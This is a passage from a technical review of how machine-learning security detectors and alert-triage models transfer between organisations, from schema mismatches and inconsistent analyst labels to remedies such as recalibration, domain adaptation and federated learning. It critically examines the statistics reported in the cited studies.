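Unlike those two studies, *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) moved models from one organisation to another. These were alert-triage models, which rank the alerts that a SIEM has already raised so that analysts can start with the most likely threats.

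### Seven fields at two organisations

The source site was an Indonesian telecommunications operator with more than 100 million subscribers. The researchers trained the models on 559,792 events from 270 days and tested them on 74,909 events from the next 90 days. Analysts had assessed each test event and judged 49.7% to be threats. The target was an Indonesian government health agency that uses IBM's QRadar SIEM. It supplied 237,783 events from November 2025 to January 2026, of which 66.4% were threats.

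The researchers moved two models without retraining them. One was an isolation forest, which gives a high score to any alert that a few random splits of the data can separate from the rest. The other was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild benign alerts and gives a high score to any alert it rebuilds badly.

Both models used seven fields. QRadar's export lacked some of them, so the researchers used substitutes. The last column shows how much each field's values differed between the sites, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap.

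| Field at the telecom operator | Field at the health agency | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Category assigned by the SIEM, as one of nine ranked values | Severity, divided by 10 | 0.348 |
| Direction of the traffic | Credibility, divided by 10 | 0.998 |
| Is there a source machine? | Same | 0.122 |
| Is there a destination machine? | Is there a target? | 0.629 |
| Is it a login event? | Missing from the export | 0.343 |
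| Hour of the day, as two numbers | Same | 0.082 and 0.114 |

The worst match was between direction, which is whether traffic is entering or leaving a network, and QRadar's credibility score, which rates how reliable the source of an event is. Ghifiardi and Rachman call this pair a "semantic mismatch".

They call the change from category to severity only a moderate shift, but it may have done more damage. Severity rates how serious an event is, while category describes its type, so the two may rank alerts differently. At the telecom operator, the category alone predicted the analysts' verdicts with an AUROC of 0.995.

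That figure is hard to reconcile with the 0.798 that a logistic regression reached in the same paper. The regression was given all seven fields and could have done much better by using the category alone. The category clearly matters, but how much is uncertain.

### Worse than picking alerts at random

The table shows how well the models ranked alerts at each site, and what share of their top 14% of alerts were threats.

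| | AUROC, telecom | AUROC, agency | Threats in top 14%, telecom | Threats in top 14%, agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.713 | 0.468 | 95.9% | 61.4% |
| Autoencoder | 0.768 | 0.473 | 86.3% | 63.0% |
| Random choice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 49.7% | 66.4% |

The top 14% of alerts at the agency were 33,289 alerts. A random selection of that size would have contained about 22,100 threats, but the isolation forest's selection contained about 20,400. The autoencoder's loss may be smaller than it appears, because the paper elsewhere reports its AUROC at the telecom operator as 0.715.

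At the agency, the isolation forest did worse than random selection in both November and January. In November, 73.2% of the alerts it selected were threats, compared with 80.5% of all alerts. In January, the figures were 50.7% and 55.5%. The shortfall was larger in November, although Ghifiardi and Rachman report that the models did much better that month than in January. The isolation forest did slightly better than random selection only in December, with 58.5% against 57.2%.

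### Schema or behaviour?

The paper attributes the failure "entirely" to the differences in the important fields, but the test can't establish this because the two organisations also differ in their staff, networks, attackers, detection rules and analysts. A field's values can differ greatly because of behaviour as well as the schema. For example, the share of alerts with a destination machine differed by about 63 percentage points, and some of that gap could reflect different kinds of alert.

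In one experiment at the telecom operator, removing the category field reduced the isolation forest's AUROC to 0.407 and the autoencoder's to 0.432, both lower than at the agency. Losing one informative field can therefore cause a failure of this size even when the people, network and attackers stay the same. Behaviour may still have affected the results at the agency.

The researchers also did not train a model on the agency's own alerts. If such a model had also scored near 0.5, the available QRadar fields might contain too little information. If it had scored 0.75, the move would be the more likely cause, but the problem could still be either the substituted fields or different behaviour. Researchers could test the schema more cleanly by loading the telecom operator's own alerts into QRadar, exporting them in the agency's format and scoring them with the original models. A common schema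 would help with such a comparison only if its fields meant the same thing at both sites.

The category field may also partly reflect what the telecom operator's own team considers a threat, and another organisation's team might disagree. Ghifiardi and Rachman warn that engineers may have revised the SIEM's categories based on analysts' past decisions.

### When the same alarm gets different labels

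Suppose a contractor tries thousands of passwords on a company's servers during an authorised security test, and a detector raises an alarm for password guessing. One company might record a true positive, because somebody was guessing passwords. Another might record a false positive, because there was no intruder. A third might use a separate label, "benign positive", for correct alarms about harmless activity.

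These choices can greatly change a detector's measured accuracy. Suppose a detector raises 100 alarms at each of two companies: 10 for intrusions, 60 for authorised activity and 30 for events it misclassified. Its precision is 70% at the company that counts authorised activity as a true positive and 10% at the one that counts it as a false positive. Moving a triage model trained on the first company's verdicts to the second would be another case of concept shift, because the model would have learned to escalate authorised tests that the second company's analysts would dismiss.

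Companies that use the same definitions can still label an event differently, because one may permit an activity that another forbids. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 people from seven security operations centres. One interviewee described a customer that sells "drop tables", a type of folding table. Every sale set off an alarm for SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a website's input, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes a database table.

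The title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of the team's alarms were false positives. The paper concludes that most such alarms are "benign triggers", in which the rule worked as designed but the activity had a legitimate reason. This conclusion is based on interviewees' impressions, not a count. Differences in how people use the term "false positive" may help explain why *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019), an earlier interview study, found that practitioners did not consider false positives a major problem.

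Companies also differ in how they count failed attacks. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 million network alerts from one SOC and treated attempts as a separate category. A company that records every attempt as a true positive will report far more attacks than one that records only successful intrusions. This might partly explain why about half of the telecom operator's alerts were threats, while a respondent to a survey by Alahmadi and colleagues put the share at one in a hundred.

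Contracts can affect labels too. Several interviewees worked for companies that monitor other organisations' networks, and one said that analysts tend to report too much to the customer "to be on the safe side". A model trained on those analysts' decisions would learn to over-report too, which may not suit a company whose own staff have to investigate everything the model escalates.

Even analysts at the same company may disagree about which alerts to escalate. At the telecom operator, three analysts reviewed the same 2,000 alerts without seeing the earlier verdicts. They escalated 62%, 17% and 24% of them, and agreed with one another no more than expected by chance. But the review sessions lasted about 45 minutes, so an analyst who finished the set in one session had less than a second and a half per alert. The disagreement may therefore be poor evidence of how analysts judge alerts in normal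 work.

### Microsoft's guided-response system

A service with many customers has to learn from all these labels at once. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes a system that groups related alerts into incidents and predicts whether the customer's analysts will call each incident a true positive, a false positive or a benign positive. Microsoft launched the system in April 2024. The table shows its results in one of Microsoft's geographic regions.

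| Customer's verdict | Predicted true positive | Predicted benign positive | Predicted false positive | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | 929 | 170 | 50 | 81% |
| Benign positive | 62 | 4,748 | 45 | 98% |
| False positive | 66 | 221 | 2,869 | 91% |

Of the 614 errors, 498 (81.1%) involved the benign positive label, either as the customer's verdict or as the prediction. Freitas and Gharib attribute this mainly to the lack of a standard definition, which leads to inconsistent labels between and within SOCs.

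The explanation is plausible, but the 81.1% figure is weak evidence for it. Benign positives made up 53% of the incidents. If the system's labels had been shuffled at random among the incidents, about 86% of the errors would have involved benign positives. The system also recognised benign positives better than the other two classes. Testing the explanation would require comparing how different customers labelled similar incidents.

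The paper describes misclassified true positives as rare, at 2.4% of all incidents. But the system gave one of the two harmless labels to 220 of the 1,149 true positives, or 19%.

Across the 12 regions in the paper, benign positives made up between 28% and 70% of the incidents that customers had labelled. Different definitions could account for some of this range, but so could different products, customers and attacks. Customers also choose which incidents to label. If one labels everything and another labels only confirmed attacks, their data will show very different attack rates even if their networks are equally safe.

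The system can learn some local habits because each customer's identifier is one of its inputs. If one customer labels every vulnerability scan a false positive and another labels every scan a benign positive, the model can in principle predict both correctly. It has no information about the labeling habits of a customer that was absent from its training data. The system also groups identifiers with fewer than ten alerts under a single generic value, so it can't learn the individual habits of very small customers.

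Freitas and Gharib split the incidents at random within each label, so the same customers could appear in both the training and test data. They also trained a separate model for each region. The average F1 of 0.87 therefore measures how well the models handle new incidents from the region they were trained on, not how well they transfer.

Another part of the system recommends similar past incidents from the same customer. Microsoft's security experts judged 94% of a sample of these recommendations relevant, but quality tended to be lower for small organisations with little history. A new customer would also start with little history.

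Microsoft also released GUIDE, a public dataset of about a million incidents recorded over two weeks at 6,100 organisations in the region shown in the table. It includes verdicts from the customers' own analysts. The standard split puts 70% of the data in the training set and 30% in the test set. To measure transfer, researchers would instead keep whole organisations out of training, then compare accuracy on those organisations with accuracy on new incidents from organisations in the training set. Some of the difference would come from how analysts at each organisation label incidents. Researchers could estimate this effect by comparing verdicts on incidents that the same detection rule produced at many organisations.

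GUIDE contains alerts and the evidence attached to them, so it can't replace raw telemetry. A login that never reached Microsoft's products, or that no detector flagged as suspicious, would not be in the data. A test on GUIDE would measure how well triage decisions transfer to a new company, but not how many intrusions a detector misses there.

### How many teams use learned detectors?

*Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang and colleagues at Google, 2025) says one study found that only 10% of participating SOCs used AI or machine-learning monitoring tools. In that study, by Alahmadi and colleagues, the 10% is two of the 20 people who answered an online survey. The survey was anonymous, so nobody knows how many SOCs the 20 worked in.

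The researchers recruited the 20 respondents through their own contacts, so the sample was not random, and most respondents worked in the security industry. Even in a random sample of that size, two positive answers would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 1% and 32%.

Newer surveys are larger but cover a broader question. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports on 444 people surveyed for the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. While 79% said they use AI or machine-learning tools, only 36% said the tools are a defined part of their SOC's operations. The SANS Institute's announcement of the survey (2026) gives the 79% as a share of SOCs, again a confusion of respondents with teams.

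AI use in SOCs has almost certainly grown since 2022, but the rise from 10% to 79% can't show how much of that growth is in learned intrusion detection. The earlier survey asked about monitoring tools, while the 79% could include an analyst who asks a chatbot to explain a suspicious script.

The surveys are more informative about local adaptation. In 2026, 38% of respondents said they use vendors' AI products without customising them, 31% customise existing tools and 20% build their own. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) put the uncustomised share at 42%. An uncustomised product may still learn a baseline at each customer, as Sentinel's login detector does, so some of the 38% are using a model that has learned from their data.

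### False alarms and local knowledge

In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their monitoring tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. Fifteen agreed that keeping up with changes to the network is difficult but necessary for understanding an alert. Few respondents used machine learning, so these answers are mostly about rule-based tools.

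Later surveys covered AI directly. AI and machine-learning tools ranked last for satisfaction in the 2025 SANS survey of SOCs. In a separate SANS survey, 66% of respondents said that AI tools generate excessive false positives, according to Dropzone AI's *SANS 2025 AI Survey Report* (2025). In the following year's survey, 63% saw significant shortcomings in AI's ability to detect or respond to threats, according to Swimlane's *A SOC Leader’s Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey* (2026). This doesn't show that only 37% trust AI, as Swimlane concludes, because people may trust a tool whose limits they know or distrust one without seeing serious shortcomings in it. Dropzone AI and Swimlane both sell automation to SOCs.

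None of these figures measures how many false alarms come from moving a detector to a new site. Even at the site where a detector was trained, most alarms can be false because attacks are rare, rules are poor or authorised activity triggers alarms. Respondents who say a product raises too many alarms usually cannot know how it performed where its developers trained it.

Low use also has several possible causes. People interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues mentioned false positives and a lack of historical data from their own organisation, both of which could be related to transfer. But they also mentioned general scepticism and the lack of an accreditation body to approve models for government networks. *The Missing Link in Network Intrusion Detection* (Dietz, Mühlhauser and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research papers for barriers to adoption and considered explanations, usability and privacy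 alongside technical performance.

The interviews are better evidence of what analysts need to know about a site. One analyst recalled a sudden flood of ICMP traffic, which machines use to test connections and report errors, that even the networking team sitting next to the SOC could not explain. It came from a new security tool that nobody had told the analysts about. Another team investigated heavy traffic from a customer to a second company before learning that the customer had just bought it. A third team learned to check a customer's working hours after being surprised by one with no traffic on Fridays.

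An anomaly detector could raise a false alarm in any of these cases, and better field names would not prevent it. The examples show that such differences exist and take up analysts' time. But they are notable cases that people remembered, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens or how it compares with missing telemetry.

The interviewees also described a great deal of local tuning. They learn what is normal for an organisation, adjust thresholds and review past alarms with customers to decide which are worth keeping. Several trusted alarms from rules they had written for a particular organisation more than those from a vendor's standard rules. Much of a detector's performance at an established site may therefore come from adjustments that would not move with the model.

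Tuning can also hide a loss of accuracy. At Google, Momeni and colleagues set each detector's threshold partly to produce a chosen average number of tickets a day. Their detector for reverse shells, which give an intruder remote control of a machine, produces about one ticket every two days. If another company adopted the model with the same target, and the model ranked attacks poorly there, the number of tickets would stay the same but fewer of them would be real attacks. If attacks were rare at both companies, the analysts might take a long time to notice.

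The tickets are an imperfect check even at Google. Momeni and colleagues use analysts' decisions on them as new training labels, but they note that an analyst may escalate a ticket for reasons unrelated to the command that triggered it, or close one as a false positive because of some other issue. A second company's tickets would have their own errors of this kind, and no one could tell from its records alone whether the model or the labels had changed.

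## Trials of remedies

Some of the tuning that analysts do by hand can be automated. A vendor can prepare a detector for unfamiliar sites before shipping it, adjust it with a new customer's unlabelled logs, or retrain it once the customer's analysts have labelled some events. A remedy that works without labels would be the most useful, because unlabelled logs start to accumulate as soon as the product is running, while labelled attacks can take years to collect.

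### Before the detector sees the target site

The simplest remedy is a standard set of flow features. Engineers generate flow records at every site with the same exporter, settings and fields, so the detector receives its inputs in the same form. This prevents schema failures, but large losses in accuracy can remain, as they did in tests by Layeghy and Portmann and by Campos on datasets that already had matching features.

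Engineers can also delete fields that identify a particular network. Fürst, Levi and Steindl (2026), in *NetVAD*, removed addresses, ports, timestamps and message contents from two datasets of traffic from internet-connected devices. An isolation forest using the remaining fields flagged 90.5% of the attacks in ToN-IoT and 5.9% of benign flows. But its training and test data came from the same test bed, so the result doesn't measure how much deletion helps at another site. A detector can also use other fields as shortcuts after the deletion, as one did with port categories in the test by Hakim and colleagues.

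Training on several sites gives a detector examples of more kinds of normal activity. The usual test is to train on all but one dataset, score the detector on the one left out, and repeat for each dataset. *BRIDGE and TCH-Net* (2026) applies this test to a detector of botnets on internet-connected devices and reports a mean F1 of 0.56. The paper concludes that a new network would need either fine-tuning on local traffic or some form of domain adaptation.

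The approach may generally perform slightly better than that score. One of the detector's inputs identifies the dataset, and the entry for the dataset left out of training kept its random starting values, which added noise. A commercial model that receives a customer identifier could have the same problem with a new customer.

### Invariant learning

Invariant learning uses the differences between training sites to select the features a detector relies on. Suppose that only intruders use a certain remote administration tool at one site, while the help desk uses it every day at another. A login chain that switches accounts is equally suspicious at both. Ordinary training on the combined data would give the tool some weight. Invariant learning should keep the account switch as a feature and drop the tool, because no single weight for the tool suits both sites.

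Arjovsky and colleagues proposed the best-known version, invariant risk minimisation, in 2019. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives its objective, which is to find a representation φ, which turns raw inputs into features, and a classifier w that minimise

Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ φ)

where Rᵉ is the error at training site e. There is one condition: w must also be the best classifier for those features at each training site separately. A feature that means different things at different sites usually breaks this condition, so φ has to leave it out.

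*Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) points out that with only one training site, the condition has no effect and the method becomes ordinary training. The guarantee that a linear model will work at every site requires more than d − r + d/r training sites, where d is the number of inputs and r is roughly the number of independent features that the model keeps. A detector that reduced 43 flow features to 10 would need at least 38 sites that differ from one another in enough ways. The method may still help with fewer sites.

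Differences in attack rates cause another problem. Suppose a feature appears in half of all attacks and 0.1% of benign windows at both sites. A window with that feature has a 33% chance of being an attack at a site where one window in 1,000 is an attack, but only a 0.5% chance at a site where one in 100,000 is. The best classifier therefore differs between the sites, and the method might discard a good feature. Developers can avoid this by reweighting the training data so that every site has the same share of attacks.

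There is little evidence from security data. Kaya and colleagues tried a version with two sandboxes, and it raised the detection rate on customers' computers by only 1.6 points.

### Recalibration

Once a detector is running at the target, its operators can reset the threshold without labels. They let it score activity for a while without raising alerts, decide how many alerts a day the analysts can handle, and choose the threshold that would have produced that number. Momeni and colleagues do this with Google's historical logs each time they retrain a model.

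Suppose a site has 200,000 benign windows a day and a limit of 20 alerts. The operators record one day of scores and set the threshold at the 99.99th percentile, so that 20 windows (0.01%) exceed it.

That threshold is based on only 20 windows. Counts of rare, independent events typically vary by about the square root of their average, which for 20 is about 4.5, or 22%. The long-run average could easily be 16 or 24 alerts a day instead of 20. A week of data would give about 140 windows above the threshold and reduce the error to about 8%, and 30 days would reduce it to 4%. Real errors are usually larger, because windows are not independent. One misconfigured server can produce 50 high scores in an hour, and a week of logs may contain no month-end processing.

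Recalibration restores the alert volume but can't improve the ranking of windows, because it only moves the threshold. The table assumes normally distributed benign and attack scores, each with a standard deviation of 1, and ten attack windows a day.

| Distance between mean attack and benign scores | AUROC | False alerts a day | Attack windows flagged a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.998 | 20 | 6.1 |
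| 3 | 0.983 | 20 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 20 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.001 |

The analysts get about 20 false alerts a day in every row. In the last row, they would wait almost three years on average for the detector to flag an attack window.

An undetected intruder in the calibration data makes the threshold too high. Suppose the first row applies, and an intruder left 200 windows in the logs on the day of calibration. Nearly all of the 20 highest scores would then belong to the intruder, and the threshold would be about 5.3 instead of 3.7. The detector would flag only 10% of attack windows instead of 61%. False alerts would almost disappear, so the calibration could appear to have worked very well.

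While that intruder stayed active, about 20 of their windows would still raise alerts each day. The greater danger is that the intruder leaves and a later one goes unnoticed. Analysts can reduce the risk by investigating the highest-scoring windows, 20 in this example, before they accept the threshold.

The damage can be worse if the detector also relearns what is normal from the same data, because it may then give the intruder's behaviour lower anomaly scores. *When Normality Shifts* (2026), a general paper on anomaly detection, assumes that the unlabelled data used for adaptation contains a small share of anomalies.

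### Updating as conditions change

Some methods keep adjusting the threshold and try to exclude suspicious data from the calculation. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026) applies this approach to machinery. The method keeps a running estimate of normal scores for each operating condition and raises an alarm when a score is far above it. A second threshold decides which scores may update the estimate, so that large deviations can't change it.

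Updating the estimate only from scores below the second threshold suits gradual change better than a move to another company. If routine work at the new site scores far above anything at the old one, the threshold could exclude it and the estimate would never adapt. An intruder who increased their activity slowly enough could also stay below the threshold and raise the estimate a little each day.

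Detectors may not improve even when they adapt only to normal data. *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough* (2026) used the labels of several time-series benchmarks to restrict adaptation to normal data. Compared with leaving the detectors unchanged, adaptation brought a clear gain in 90 of 180 cases. The effect on the area under the precision-recall curve ranged from a loss of 0.22 to a gain of 0.58, with a median gain of only 0.003. These benchmarks aren't security data, but the results suggest that excluding intruders' activity from the data would solve only part of the problem.

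Drift detection is meant to show operators when a model needs updating. *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) uses a statistical test to compare the distributions of a model's outputs on old and new samples. If the distributions differ, the method selects a small set of old and new samples that together resemble the new distribution, and retrains the model on them. The system assigns pseudo-labels to the new samples instead of having an analyst label them.

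A test like this would almost always report a shift at a new company. With 200,000 scores from each site, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects a gap of about 0.4 percentage points between the cumulative distributions. Most gaps that small would be harmless, and the test could still miss a harmful concept shift. Retraining on pseudo-labels can also reinforce errors, for example by making the model more confident that the new site's vulnerability scanner is an intruder.

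### Making two sites look alike

Domain adaptation uses labelled source data and unlabelled target data to build features that work at both sites. The adversarial version trains three parts together:

1. An encoder turns each item's inputs into a list of features.
2. An attack classifier uses those features to separate attacks from benign activity, learning from the source site's labels.
3. A site classifier tries to guess from the same features which site each item came from.

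Training adjusts the encoder to help the attack classifier and hinder the site classifier. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) does this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the site classifier. The layer passes features forward unchanged but multiplies the corrections sent back during training by −1, so a correction that would have made the site easier to guess makes it harder instead.

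Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, describe the goal of such methods as minimising, apart from a term that limits the model's complexity,

source error + c × D

where D is the distance between the two sites' features and c sets how much that distance matters. These correspond to the first two terms of Ben-David and colleagues' bound. Changing the features can increase the third term, λ, which is the combined error of the best joint classifier.

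If attack rates differ between the source and the target, a classifier that makes no errors at the source must misclassify some of the target's traffic when the two sites' feature distributions are perfectly aligned. Suppose 10% of the source's training windows are attacks, because the developers collected many examples, while the target has 2 attacks among 200,000 windows a day. The classifier flags 10% of the source's windows, so after perfect alignment it also flags 10% of the target's, or 20,000 windows a day. At least 19,998 of those are benign.

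The encoder has therefore matched benign activity at the target with attacks at the source. This would probably be the benign activity that already looked most like an attack, such as vulnerability scans and administrators' sessions. If attacks were more common at the target than at the source, the encoder would instead match some of the target's attacks with benign activity at the source, and the detector would miss them.

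Wu and colleagues prove the general result that if the source error and D are both zero, the target error is at least the difference between the two attack rates. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) gives a related lower bound on any algorithm's combined error at both sites. When attack rates differ, closer alignment raises this bound.

Equal attack rates don't remove the danger. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the source's inputs lie between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 are attacks. The target's inputs lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are attacks. A detector that flags everything between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no errors at either site.

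An encoder can make the two sites indistinguishable by adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input, so that both sets lie between 0 and 1. The attacks then fall in the upper half of that range at the source and the lower half at the target. A detector that classifies every source input correctly therefore misclassifies every target input, and λ rises from 0 to 1.

Wu and colleagues propose a looser form of alignment for unequal attack rates. It lets the two distributions differ, as long as no feature value is more than 1 + β times as common at the target as at the source. In the example with 10% attacks at the source, a β of about 0.11 would allow a detector with no errors at either site. They add that training may still find a bad alignment that satisfies the rule, and that this problem affects every adversarial method they know of.

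Developers could also leave the source's attacks out of the alignment step, since nearly everything in the target's logs is benign. This would remove most of the mismatch in attack rates, but the encoder could still match one site's administrators with the other's office staff.

Other methods replace the site classifier with a direct measure of the distance between the sites' features. *Intrusion Detection in Heterogeneous Networks with Domain-Adaptive Multi-Modal Learning* (Varghese and Taghiyarrenani, 2025) uses maximum mean discrepancy. This measure adds the average similarity between items within each site and subtracts twice the average similarity between items from different sites. The result is zero when the two sets of features have the same distribution.

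The paper reports that its model clearly outperformed ordinary neural networks, but the experiments provide little evidence about how it would perform at an unfamiliar company. The model was trained on labels from both "domains", and some domains were different subsets of the 77 features in a single dataset. Combining two such subsets teaches a model to handle different fields from the same network, which is closer to reconciling schemas than to moving between sites.

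### Retraining with labels from the target

Even a few labels can help a lot when the change is narrow. *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection* (2024) adapted a detector to new malware families with 20 labelled samples from each and averaged over 98% accuracy. With the same number of labels, domain adaptation did better than continuing to train the old model, which did better than training from scratch. However, the study did not test a move between enterprises.

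A company may struggle to collect twenty labelled attacks. If one window in 100,000 is an attack, analysts who labelled 10,000 windows chosen at random would probably find none. They have to label suspicious windows or stage attacks instead, and neither method gives a representative sample of attacks.

Retraining can also make a detector worse. *IDSMorph* (2026) gave several existing detectors varying amounts of labelled target data, with attacks of the same category in the source and target datasets. Some gained more than 5.6 points of F1, while others lost 27.19 points when the shift was large. *IDSMorph* attributes the losses to overfitting to particular attacks. False-positive rates stayed above 45% at several mixtures of source and target data. Its own detector adjusts its decision boundaries without labels or retraining, which avoids this kind of overfitting.

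Some scores that look like successful adaptation also depend on a large amount of target data. *Collaborative Zone-Adaptive Zero-Day Intrusion Detection for IoBT* (2026) moved a detector for networks of military devices from ToN-IoT to UNSW-NB15 and reached 71.64% accuracy after retraining some of the detector's models on 110,794 flows from UNSW-NB15. Attacks made up 63% of those flows, so if the test data had a similar mix, labelling every flow an attack would have been about 63% accurate.

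Analyst feedback is a more practical source of labels because it comes from work analysts already do. Momeni and colleagues compared two versions of Google's reverse-shell detector on a year of distinct command lines. One kept its original training, while the other was retrained daily with analysts' verdicts on earlier tickets, starting with 180 days of verdicts already collected. New verdicts initially counted as much as the original training data, then lost weight steadily until they dropped out after 180 days.

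| | Fixed model | Retrained daily |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 43 | 53 |
| False positives | 107 | 30 |
| Precision | 29% | 64% |

The retrained model found every attack that the fixed one did and ten more, with less than a third of the false positives. At the detector's usual rate of about one ticket every two days, 180 days would produce only about 90 verdicts, so a modest number of labels may be enough. This is the best evidence here that local feedback works, although it comes from one company and one detector.

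The table can't include the number of attacks that both models missed, because the system sends only its highest-scoring events to analysts, and an attack with a low score never gets a label. Momeni and colleagues accept this because attacks are so rare that the model can still learn from the high-scoring ones. That reasoning is weaker at a new company if the detector initially ranks events poorly, since analysts would mostly label benign events and the model would have few attacks to learn from.

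### Sharing a model without sharing logs

Federated learning lets several companies train one model without pooling their logs. A central server sends the current model to each company, which trains it on its own data and returns the updated weights (the numbers inside the model). The server averages these weights, usually giving companies with more data more influence, and sends out the result. The process repeats for many rounds.

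This could help a company with few attacks of its own. Hakim and colleagues cite a study of three industrial datasets in which a model trained on only one lost up to 30 points of macro F1 (the average F1 over all classes) when tested on another.

Averaging works poorly when companies need different models. Suppose the weight for "logged in to 40 machines" should be +2 at a company where only intruders do this, and −2 at one where the vulnerability scanner does. A simple average gives 0, which helps neither company. If the first company has nine times as much data, the weighted average is +1.6, and the second company gets false alarms about its scanner. *Federated Learning in the Wild* (2025) notes that standard averaging converges poorly when clients' data differ in content and size, as they often do in security.

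Personalised federated learning lets each company adjust the shared model. Azad and Atkison (2026), in *Hierarchical Personalized Federated Learning for Fine-Grained Intrusion Detection*, combine updates in several tiers and then personalise the model for each client. In tests across clients, their method reached a micro F1 of 0.9294 on a four-class task, compared with 0.9140 for models that each client trained alone. The gain is small, and all the clients' data came from CIC-IDS2017, so they shared a network and a flow exporter.

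Many federated experiments simulate the differences between companies by dividing up existing datasets. Herrera Logroño (2026), in *Federated Naive Bayes with Real Mixture of Gaussians and Institutional Governance Regularization*, divided three public datasets using Dirichlet distributions, which give each simulated institution its own random mix of data. The method weights each institution partly by the quality of its security management, and it did better than weighting by size on all three datasets. Dividing one network's records this way changes how common each class is at each institution, but account names, job roles and network layout don't vary as they would between real companies.

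*PROTEAN* (2025) also has participants exchange prototypes of attack types. A prototype is a typical feature vector for one class, so a company that has never seen an attack type can compare its own activity with another company's prototype. This addresses the shortage of attack labels, but a prototype is only useful if the features mean the same thing at both companies. A benign scanner's feature vector could be very close to another company's prototype for scanning attacks.

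To measure how a federated model would perform at a company that took no part in training, researchers would have to leave whole companies out of every training round and test the model on their data without personalising it.

### Pretrained traffic models

A pretrained model learns general patterns from a large collection of data before developers adapt it to a task. Researchers hope that a model pretrained on traffic from many networks will learn features that also work on a new one. Fürst and colleagues used netFound, a public model of network traffic with about 781 million parameters. They kept it fixed and trained a second model to compress and rebuild its output for benign traffic. A flow gets a high anomaly score when the second model rebuilds netFound's output for that flow badly.

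On ToN-IoT, the pretrained detector's macro F1 was 95.9%, compared with 19.0% for the same design trained from scratch. Its lead over the isolation forest, which reached 88.9% without pretraining, was much smaller. On the second dataset, IoT-23, the pretrained detector's macro F1 was 47.6%. It found 3.4% of the port scans there, because each scan consisted of a single packet and was easy to reconstruct.

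Neither dataset tested the detector on an unseen site. For each dataset, the researchers trained the second network on its benign traffic and chose the threshold using 1,287 of its benign flows and 2,000 of its attacks. They also chose different settings for each dataset, which required only benign traffic. On ToN-IoT, the detector flagged 96.2% of attacks and 5.0% of benign flows. At a site with 200,000 benign flows a day, that false-positive rate would produce 10,000 false alerts a day.

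*Self-Supervised Learning of Graph Representations for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) presents GraphIDS, which learns to rebuild summaries of each flow and its neighbours. GraphIDS doesn't need a fixed list of machines, so in principle it could run on a new company's network without retraining. But its macro F1 of 99.61% on a version of UNSW-NB15 comes from a random split of one dataset, with a threshold chosen on labelled data from the same split. According to the paper, abrupt shifts could cause more false alarms or missed attacks.

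### Language models that read command lines

Detectors that use command lines may transfer better than those that use login counts, because operating systems and common tools use the same commands everywhere. A command that connects a shell to an outside address looks much the same at any company. Benign commands vary more. Hydra, for example, is the name of both a password-cracking tool and a popular program for managing software settings, so the name is weak evidence of an attack at a company whose developers use the settings program.

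*Intrusion Detection at Scale with the Assistance of a Command-line Language Model* (2024) trained a language model on more than 30 million command lines and tested the detector on 10 million others. Both sets came from a production cloud service, so the test measured performance on new commands, not at a new site.

Momeni and colleagues came closer to testing a detector on an unseen site. They trained a reverse-shell detector without any Google logs, on 20,000 command lines that a language model had written from analysts' instructions, then tested it on a year of Google's investigation tickets. Its best F1 was 0.95, compared with 0.88 for a detector trained on 3,570 examples that an expert had collected by hand.

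The 0.95 is still an optimistic estimate for another company. It uses the threshold that worked best on the test data, and the test contained only events that had already led to a ticket, not the billions of ordinary events that Google records each day. Google's analysts also designed the training data for their own purposes.

A simple model that counted short sequences of words did as well in these tests as two models that represent the meaning of a command. It replaced network addresses and other numbers with placeholders, which removed some site-specific detail. Momeni and colleagues think the simple model benefited from the small training set and from short, distinctive fragments that the larger models represented less distinctly.

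General language models can also judge activity without training on a site's logs. In *From Noise to Signal*, Henshaw and Karmakar (2026) gave three such models descriptions of 75 login scenarios from a test bed. The best, Llama 3.1 8B, had an F1 of 91.8%. Calling every scenario an attack would have scored 81%, because the published figures imply that 51 of the 75 were anomalous.

The same figures imply that it raised false alarms on 2 of the 24 normal scenarios. With so few scenarios, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 27%, and even 1% would mean 2,000 false alerts in a day of 200,000 windows. The test bed was new to the models, but their instructions listed seven behavioural cues to look for, and the researchers who wrote those cues had also created the scenarios.

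*Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, from the security company CrowdStrike, of a language model trained to triage alerts from Windows computers. Its inputs are the command lines of the program that caused the alert and of the two programs before it in the chain, and how common the program is locally and worldwide. A second model estimates how likely each verdict is to be correct. The researchers trained on eight weeks of analysts' labels, set thresholds on the next two weeks and tested on the week after that.

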